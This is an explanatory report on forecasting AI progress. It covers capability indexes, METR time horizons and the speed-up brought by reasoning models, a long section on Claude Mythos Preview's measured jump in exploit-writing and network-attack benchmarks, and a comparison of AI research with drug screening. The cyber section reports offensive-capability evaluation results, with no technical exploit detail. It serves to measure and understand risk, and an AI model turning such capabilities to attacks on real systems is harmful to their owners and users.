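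o1 came between two and three years after step-by-step prompting, or seven years after the 2017 reinforcement-learning algorithm that DeepSeek later simplified. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview. First-in-class drugs took a median of 22 years from first publication to approval, and even a follow-on drug with a known target usually takes years. Developers of reasoning models can check answers automatically and don't have to wait for clinical trials.

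### How Epoch AI's index works

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because weak models all score close to zero and strong ones all score close to 100%. The method behind the index comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and assumes that

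$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above that level scores 73%, and one three units above it scores 95%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. The original analysis used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models' results link those benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

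A single number hides some differences between models. For example, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the more basic objection that a forecaster can't say progress jumped or sped up without a scale on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, and AI has no such scale. Each extra point on the ECI multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. This is a sensible convention, but a point could mean much more for real work at one level than at another. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring the distance between them.

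### A jump and a steeper slope

Subject to that caution, the change is large. Epoch AI fitted one line to ten record-setting models without reasoning training, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It fitted another to 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The line for models without reasoning training rises by 6 points a year, and the line for reasoning models rises by 14.

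On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the older trend line stood at 132.6 and the newer one at 137.3. Reasoning models therefore began with a jump of 4.7 points, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. By June 2026 the newer line had reached 162, while the older one, extended to the same date, would have been at about 144. The initial jump accounts for less than 5 points of the 18-point gap, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest. At the old rate, models would not have reached 162 until 2029.

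The change would have been hard to recognise as it happened. Epoch AI's older trend gives a 90% range of about 127 to 138 for a record-setting model in September 2024, and o1-mini scored 136.6, so a forecaster could reasonably have called it a good model on the old trend. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December, above the top of the range, but one high score could not show that later models would also improve faster. Ho and colleagues detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months in simulated data. That seems optimistic for real models, because the old and new trends differ by only about two points after three months, while the uncertainty range for a single model's score is often three to five points wide.

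Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether a jump, a change of slope or a smooth curve best described AI progress. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results on four measures and checked how well each predicted the following six months. On the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, two separate lines described the data best overall, with a one-off jump between them and a second trend two to three times as fast as the first. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so the evidence for a sharp break is weaker than the evidence that progress sped up.

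The fourth measure, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which may not suit what they learned through reinforcement learning. There was also only about a year of earlier data, so a speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the training method, because developers, within a few months, used more reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning and gave them more computing power to answer each question. Epoch AI treats every new model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so there is no later group without such training for comparison.

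### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon as a measure of progress. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR pays experts to attempt each task and times the successful attempts. It then runs a model several times on every task, fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to human time, not to how long the model works, and the model's chance of success can vary widely among two-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on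 the rest.

METR originally found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January update with more long tasks, shows how much the rate depends on the period measured.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (about 7 months) | 3.6 times |
| 2023 onwards | 131 days (about 4 months) | 7 times |
| 2024 onwards | 89 days (about 3 months) | 17 times |

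In the first half of 2026, METR's estimate for models since 2023 stayed at about four months. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* gives it as 129 days in data up to April. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. The table's figures of seven, four and three months are good evidence that progress has been faster since 2023 or 2024 than before. They cannot show whether it was still speeding up during 2026, because they come from overlapping sets of models and METR published all of them in January.

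The horizons are less certain than their rate of growth. In the January update, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the doubling time unchanged, but one that grows with the length of the task would change it. METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility the reanalysis could not test.

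### Gains where answers are easy to check

Epoch AI warns that the three measures showing acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming. Developers have worked especially hard on these subjects, and a computer can check the answers, as the training method requires. Progress in other subjects may have sped up less.

METR's November update included some tasks that depend more on judgment. When models designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the group expects of its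 employees. These results show that models are weaker at such work. Finding out whether they are also improving at it more slowly would take repeated tests over several years, as METR has done for software.

### Who could have foreseen it

Someone who extended the pretraining trend from 2024 would have predicted that models would reach their June 2026 level almost three years later than they did. The scaling law for loss could have been perfectly accurate without helping to predict the faster progress, because it describes a different kind of training.

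A forecaster who expected some new method to arrive would have done better. If methods this important appear once every five years on average, the Poisson formula gives a 33% chance of at least one in the next two years, which is high enough that any forecast should include a faster path. The published work on step-by-step prompting also suggested where to look, but many other ideas looked promising in 2022 and changed little, and nothing in that work showed that the rate of progress would double.

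Even after o1, the size of the effect was hard to predict. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen a reasonable case that much more reinforcement learning would bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 was released that month, and METR estimated its time horizon at a little over two hours, later revised to about three and a half. Greenblatt concluded that progress had become somewhat faster, without very large jumps. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about six months later than the case had suggested.

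Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes an apparent error in the other direction. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. When METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. But that single estimate is weak evidence of how far off her forecast was, because its 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end, Opus 4.6 would have been barely ahead of the previous record of about five hours, and at the high end it would already have passed her 80th percentile for December.

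New classes of drug are hard to forecast for similar reasons. In 1935 a forecaster could have predicted more relatives of Prontosil, but not penicillin. Once one drug has shown that a mechanism works, others that use it are much easier to predict, as R1 was after o1. The main difference is that a new drug class usually improves the treatment of certain diseases once, while reasoning training also sped up later progress. In that respect it is closer to Waksman's method of screening soil microbes, which produced a series of new antibiotics.

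Soil screening kept up its early rate for about two decades, but Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models covers less than two years. Some of the speed-up may be temporary, because a company that devotes 1% of its computing power to reinforcement learning can increase that share a hundredfold without buying more chips, but only once. On the other hand, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found signs of a further speed-up, probably due mostly to AI helping with the research. A forecaster who extends the 14-point trend therefore risks missing a change in the rate, just as one who extended the 6-point trend in 2024 did.

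## Claude Mythos Preview: a measured jump in cyber capability in April 2026

Reasoning models changed the pace of progress in many subjects over nearly two years, whereas Claude Mythos Preview was a single model that moved well ahead of the trend in one subject, cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the company withheld the model from general release largely because of its cyber skills. Anthropic instead gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. Outside testers soon disagreed about whether those skills were a break from the earlier trend.

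### Finding a weakness and using it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone do what its makers meant to prevent. An exploit is code that takes advantage of such a flaw. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are separate skills, and an attacker needs both.

AI models could find software flaws before they could reliably exploit them. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, found dozens of ways to crash the Firefox browser but produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic turned the exploit task into a formal test, with some of the browser's defences removed, and Mythos Preview succeeded far more reliably. Nearly all its successes relied on the same two flaws, which makes the result less broad, but it still beat earlier models when Anthropic took those flaws out.

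An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better when the two flaws were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic's researchers suspected that the model had recognised these flaws as the most promising but couldn't turn them into exploits.

### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one score using a variant of the ECI method. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of a straight-line trend through the results since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same month, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Because these intervals overlap, the evidence that both models were ahead of trend is stronger than the evidence that one was far ahead of the other.

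Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from the hardest tests. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two that appeared only after the model was announced. ExploitBench uses 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview gained full control of that part for 21 of them. No other model did so in the same setup, though another did it twice with specially built software. ExploitGym gives models two hours for each of 898 vulnerabilities, with security defences switched off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 in the intended way, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6.

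Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude trials, but ExploitBench's academic creators checked the results. A more serious concern is that counting only complete exploits can make gradual improvement look sudden, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed for arithmetic. But ExploitBench also gives partial credit for 16 achievements on the way to full control, and Epoch AI used those partial scores, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the whole jump. It may still exaggerate the part that comes from ExploitGym.

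### Why early comparisons disagreed

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, where an attack requires many linked steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, covers an early version of the model. On a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours, this version succeeded in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 also succeeded in three of ten attempts, so the two seemed equal.

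AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that this version completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed an attack on a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten. The partners in Project Glasswing had this stronger version, so the claim that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equal was right only about the earlier one. However, ten attempts are too few to establish that the newer version is better than GPT-5.5. If the two were equally good, chance alone would give Mythos Preview a lead this large about one time in five on the first network and one time in ten on the second.

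Both networks also lack active defenders, and the tests don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

Many benchmarks were also saturated, meaning that the best models scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench challenge that Anthropic gave it, on every attempt.

The strongest argument against a jump comes from *How good is Mythos?*, an essay from May 2026. It pools the public cyber results then available and estimates that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead of trend (2.6 months at the 90th percentile) and GPT-5.5 1.36 months ahead. The essay also points out that Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt on AISI's first network, so the first complete attack was a smaller advance than it sounded.

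The essay relies most on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known vulnerability from a description. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, almost exactly on trend. The essay treats CyberGym as having plenty of room for improvement, but Epoch AI considers it essentially saturated. Some of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw, and its instructions don't make clear that a model must use only that flaw. Epoch AI is probably right, because ExploitBench and ExploitGym show large differences between models that score much closer together on CyberGym. A Microsoft benchmark in the essay also shows no break from the trend, but it tests a defensive skill, writing rules to detect attacks.

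The essay appeared before AISI's results for the newer version and before the two exploit benchmarks, so its low estimate is out of date. Its objection about dates still matters, because other models are dated from their general release but Mythos Preview from its announcement, and moving that date by a month changes the size of the jump by a month. A record of only what the public could use would show no such jump from Anthropic even by September, because the safeguards on the related models it had released, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, passed cyber requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

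### More vulnerabilities, and more people looking

The evidence for a jump in the ability to find vulnerabilities is weaker. Epoch AI counted publicly recorded high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. These counts will probably rise, because organisations often record vulnerabilities some time after finding them.

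But the number of flaws found depends on how much people search as well as on how good the model is. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI had a similar programme. An older model with the same budget and attention might have found many of the same flaws. The security company AISLE claims that even some small public models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

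Reports from Anthropic's partners are positive but inconclusive. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but saw no entirely new kinds of vulnerability. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that AI models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks, but these included OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. The partners also received free access, so they were not neutral.

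The result on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests that the improvement was modest. Curl's developers had already searched the code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead developer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and it had been checked unusually well, so there may have been little left to find.

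A test with a fixed list of targets avoids the problem of spending. The closest example is Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz benchmark, in which a model has to find a flaw in a program and then exploit it. Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8. This improvement is clear but much smaller than the tenfold difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym.

Mythos Preview may have helped defenders more by checking suspected vulnerabilities than by finding them. A model that can write an exploit can show that a flaw is real and serious, so people waste less time on false alarms. Epoch AI considers this a likely practical advantage, and the internet company Cloudflare reported few false alarms.

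### Forecasts made before April

Two groups had measured how quickly cyber skills were improving before Mythos Preview appeared, and both used time horizons like METR's.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | Leading models up to that date |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | Leading models since late 2024 |
| Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | Models since 2024, before Mythos Preview |

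AISI measures the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Its February estimate implied that this length would grow by about a third between February and April. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than that, but AISI could not say by how much because its tasks were too short. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI published the February estimate in May, after the new models had exceeded it, so outside forecasters could not have used it. AISI also warned that its fitted curve was not a prediction.

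The Lyptus trend was similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and another recent model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that took experts about three hours. Extending the trend to April gives a task length of nearly four hours. Mythos Preview's perfect record on AISI's longest tasks suggests that this estimate was much too low, although the two groups used different tasks.

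Anthropic seems to have published no forecast of cyber skills before April. During training, it did see early signs that the model would have very strong general abilities, though these signs were not about exploits. The company was worried enough to hold a 24-hour safety review, its first of that kind, before staff began using an early version widely in February.

### Four explanations

Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes many private tests, also showed a jump in general ability. The trend became between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the company placed the bend. The range is wide because the later trend is based on very few models. Still, the bend raised the possibility that AI was already helping Anthropic build better AI, in which case progress might keep accelerating.

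Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. It kept the details secret, so outsiders have to rely largely on its word. Later models provide a better test, because they should have moved further above the old trend if each model were helping to build the next. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, was back on the old trend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports a score of 161.3 for that model in June, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. That gain of 2.4 points in two months roughly matches Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, although the two scales are not directly comparable. METR, which tested Mythos 5 before its release, also considered it roughly on trend.

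In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the jump as a one-time event that had shifted the whole trend upwards. AI help with research therefore seems unlikely to explain the April jump. It may better explain later progress, since METR found signs that such help was speeding up Anthropic's research by October.

Mythos Preview may have jumped ahead simply because it was a larger model. In support of this, *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on Anthropic's next release, argues that Opus 4.7 returned to the old trend because it lacked the extra size. The argument is plausible for general ability, but Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models. Opus 4.7 is also a poor test for cyber skills, because Anthropic had tried to reduce those skills in that model, according to Bathgate in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*.

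Claude Opus 5, from July, is a more informative comparison. Anthropic judged it comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research skills, and it scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the company's general index. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were very close in general ability, but Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better on almost every cyber test. Size may be part of the reason, or Anthropic may have held back Opus 5's cyber skills too.

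Anthropic may also have been catching up with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives Anthropic's February model 156 on the public ECI and OpenAI's March model 160. By the estimates in *How good is Mythos?*, Mythos Preview would have scored between 160 and 162, which is one or two months ahead of the trend for all developers but five to seven months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. Catching up therefore explains much of the jump in general ability, but not the jump in cyber skills, because Epoch AI's seven-month figure for cyber skills is measured against models from all developers.

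General skills at working independently could explain why exploit writing improved so much more than general ability. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model's cyber skills came from general training. An exploit takes many steps, so a small improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing. GPT-5.5 was also ahead of trend, and AISI estimated a doubling time for cyber tasks close to the 4.2 months it calculated from METR's software tasks. Both facts suggest a cause that several developers shared.

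The jump most likely happened because earlier models were already close to writing complete exploits and Anthropic then made a one-off improvement, which may have included making the model larger. No published evidence separates the effect of size from that of better training.

### How quickly others followed

Later cyber results also look more like a single jump than a faster trend. On the OSS-Fuzz test, Mythos 5 caused a crash 80% of the time, only slightly more often than Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, which requires complete attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on Anthropic's tests.

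In July, AISI said Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber skills since its testing began. It found that GLM-5.2, the strongest cyber model anyone could download, was four to seven months behind the leading models. But it estimated this gap by matching GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which both came before the jump. Matching Mythos Preview could take longer, because developers would also have to make up the extra seven months of progress. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to be widely available in six to twelve months, or between late November 2026 and May 2027.

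### Right about the direction, wrong about the size

Forecasters who expected cyber skills to keep improving were right, but their trends didn't predict how large the next improvement would be, and therefore when models would reach a given level. Epoch AI's trend implied that a model as good as Mythos Preview would arrive around November 2026, with an uncertainty range of July 2026 to May 2027. The error for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was much smaller, so a forecaster who had seen only that model in April might have kept the old trend and allowed for slightly faster progress.

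Forecasters were partly right about which ability would emerge. AISI had been building cyber tests since 2023, so an advance in cyber skills was no surprise. But AISI's trend and Lyptus's each gave a single figure for cyber skills, and neither predicted that writing exploits would improve much more than finding vulnerabilities. There was little data for a separate forecast of complete exploits. No public exploit benchmark was hard enough for Mythos Preview when it came out, and the best earlier result on Firefox was two successes in several hundred attempts.

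## How AI development compares with drug screening

The public sees finished models such as Mythos Preview, but these are a small part of what AI companies build and test. Drug companies also discard most candidates before anyone outside hears of them. How closely the two industries resemble each other depends largely on this unseen work.

### What the research budget pays for

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth went to the final training runs that produced its released models. The rest paid for trial runs of various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and models that were never released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made a similar calculation for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when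 they went public.

| Company | Period | R&D computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figure is rough. Epoch AI took the total from press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors, and estimated the cost of each model separately. For GPT-4.5 it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour, which puts the cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. But OpenAI's final runs would need to have cost five times the estimate to use up half the budget, so the main finding probably holds.

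Companies behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% without its Hailuo video models, whose cost is very uncertain.

Some of the remaining money pays for things other than search, such as synthetic data, which is often used to train the final model. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final training runs do, so they account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

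Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI development in terms a drug chemist would recognise: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again." Anthropic says major ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, are exceptions that arrive years apart, and that most progress comes in small steps between them.

### How much progress comes from better methods

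A company can improve a model by buying more computing power, without discovering anything. The comparison with drug screening therefore depends on how much progress comes from algorithmic improvements, meaning better network designs, training procedures or data that get more out of the same computing power.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. He also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which makes sense if researchers need it to find better algorithms.

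Outside estimates roughly agree with him. Ho and colleagues found that reaching a given capability takes about six times less training compute each year. Training compute has been growing by about 3.7 times a year. The two effects multiply, so their shares are easiest to compare on a logarithmic scale. The share due to algorithms is

$$\frac{\ln 6}{\ln 6 + \ln 3.7} \approx 58\%.$$

With an older estimate of three times a year, the share falls to 46%. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the AI-safety group MIRI, puts the yearly gain much higher, at 16 to 60 times, which would raise the share to between 68% and 76%. But a commenter on LessWrong, where the paper also appeared, objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of computing power inefficiently, so later models could match them with far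 less. The objection is a good one, because catching up with an inefficient model is easier than improving on the best methods. A share of around half or somewhat more seems the safest estimate.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the effects of better data and better training recipes. They trained small models using different combinations of the publicly known recipe and the best-known public dataset from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 44 in six years, nearly halving it each year.

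Patel and Han's largest training runs used at most about a millionth of the computing power of a leading company's, so these numbers may not apply at the frontier. They point out that large models may need less careful filtering of their data, and that better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible. Their history of the datasets still shows that by 2025, developers were choosing text with a program trained to predict which documents would improve a model's performance. The developers didn't need a theory of why those documents helped to find a filter that worked.

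### What AI development shares with a screen

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) describes progress in AI software as trying ideas and seeing which ones work. Researchers supply the ideas and use computing power to test them. Nobody has a theory that predicts which skills the next model will gain, and pretraining loss, the quantity developers can predict best, is a poor guide to those skills.

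The Japanese news summary *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) describes four OpenAI models that Kaplan used to show that loss doesn't reflect the effect of reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, while o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. Across the four models, the correlation between loss and capability is close to zero. Because Kaplan chose these examples to make his point, they exaggerate the problem. He also calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be straight after pretraining.

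Small tests can also mislead developers about which methods are worth using. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Suppose it improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and by a factor of four in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer who tested it only in the small run might well drop it. Domagk could have dropped his dye KL-695 in the same way.

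Even the trend in loss can change abruptly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI may have improved its methods or bought chips more quickly, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that a scaling law failed. But someone who had extended three years of smooth data would have greatly underestimated the recent fall in loss.

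### Where the comparison breaks down

A compound that fails in a drug screen contributes little to the next one, and chemists can rarely merge two successful drugs into a better one. AI developers, by contrast, can combine a better data filter and a better training procedure in one model and use both in every later model. In Patel and Han's experiments, adding one contribution from the data and another from the training procedure accounted for 88% of the variation in scores, so gains from one mostly did not depend on the other.

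This accumulation makes progress smoother. Suppose improvements arrive at random and together give a sixfold gain in efficiency in an average year. If each improvement raises efficiency by 5%, an average year has about 37 of them, and with luck varying from year to year, the annual gain would typically fall between 4.5-fold and 8-fold. If each raises it by 50%, an average year has only four or five, and the typical range is 2.6-fold to 14-fold. The many small steps that Anthropic describes therefore help explain why broad indexes of AI ability follow fairly straight lines for a year or two at a time.

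Developers can also repair a model that falls short by training it further. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Chemists who alter a failed drug have a new compound and must start its safety tests again.

Small AI experiments predict some results of large ones very well. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss more accurately than any laboratory test predicts a drug's effect on patients. OpenAI's task was easier than the one in Davidson's example, because it was extending one recipe to a larger size, not choosing between recipes. But a developer who is unsure how a method will scale can try it at several intermediate sizes before paying for a final run, while a drug company has only animal tests between cell cultures and human trials.

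The candidates are not random draws either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. If people or AI systems can rank ideas before testing them, the search is at least partly guided.

AI development is best seen as a search for methods whose results accumulate in one product. Its general progress is easier to forecast than a drug screen's, because an AI company does not depend on any single idea. Forecasting which particular skill a new model will have is much more like forecasting the result of a drug screen.

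In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Albergotti (2026) applies the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" to biology. Sutton argued in 2019 that researchers had held AI back by building in their own ideas about how minds work. Albergotti expects biology, too, to advance by trial and error on an industrial scale. But GSK's search for antibiotics was already industrial, and it produced no drug. Trial and error has worked well in AI partly because a computer can check a guess about the next fragment of text against the actual text immediately and at almost no cost. More robots alone would not give drug researchers such a good test.

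### The two fields side by side

The table compares the quantities that matter most for forecasting. The last column shows how much anyone knows about the AI figure.

| Quantity | Drug discovery | AI development | Basis for the AI entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a full test | Over $2 billion for the whole process from the pre-clinical stage | $130 million to $1.2 billion for GPT-4.5's final run | Estimated; cost of a typical small experiment unknown |
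| Time for a full test | Several months for Phase 1, one to four years for Phase 3 | 90 to 165 days for GPT-4.5's final run | Estimated |
| Hit rate | 1–2 in 10,000 from compound library to approval, 6–20% from Phase 1 | Share of experiments that improve a model | Unknown |
| Lag from idea to use | Median of 22 years for first-in-class drugs | Two to three years from step-by-step prompting to o1 | Measured, for one case |
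| Independence of candidates | Limited: related compounds and drugs with the same target tend to fail together | Probably low: successive models share data and methods | Estimated from how developers work |
| Predictive validity: early tests | Rarely measured, probably low for many diseases | Small runs predicted GPT-4's loss very accurately | Measured, for loss only |
| Predictive validity: benchmarks and real work | Not applicable | No reliable correlation | Unknown |
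| Surprise frequency | About 4% of approved small molecules, perhaps 13% of breakthroughs | No agreed count | Unknown |

The lag for AI looks very short, but it is based on a single success, and both it and the median for drugs leave out ideas that never worked.

The missing hit rate is the most serious gap. AI companies have reason to keep it secret, because a list of failed experiments would save a competitor a lot of money. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how they divide their computing power between uses, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this kind of information. Such figures would show how much computing power companies use for searching, but not how many ideas they tried or how many worked.

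A falling hit rate could be an early warning that a line of research is running out of discoveries, as repeat finds were for companies screening soil microbes. But an AI company whose experiments were failing more often could hide the problem for years by running more experiments.

### High scores and useful work

Benchmarks are the usual test of a finished model, but they can mislead, much as a laboratory test of a drug can. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give three reasons in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Designers often build benchmarks to distinguish new models from older ones, without comparing either with human workers. They also favour tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models for a particular benchmark.

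Hong and her colleagues gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the results to the standard they expect of people. In October 2026, the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

In the following month's results, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Hong found that Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on Epoch AI's own work. A forecaster who relied only on the index would have expected the two models to be about equally useful.

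This evidence comes from one small organisation, and grading by hand leaves room for personal taste. But Epoch AI also produces the index, so it had no obvious reason to make the index look bad. Six models are far too few to calculate a useful correlation between benchmark scores and performance on real work. Drug researchers have the same problem with their tests.

### When AI runs the experiments

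AI is now doing some of the searching itself. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

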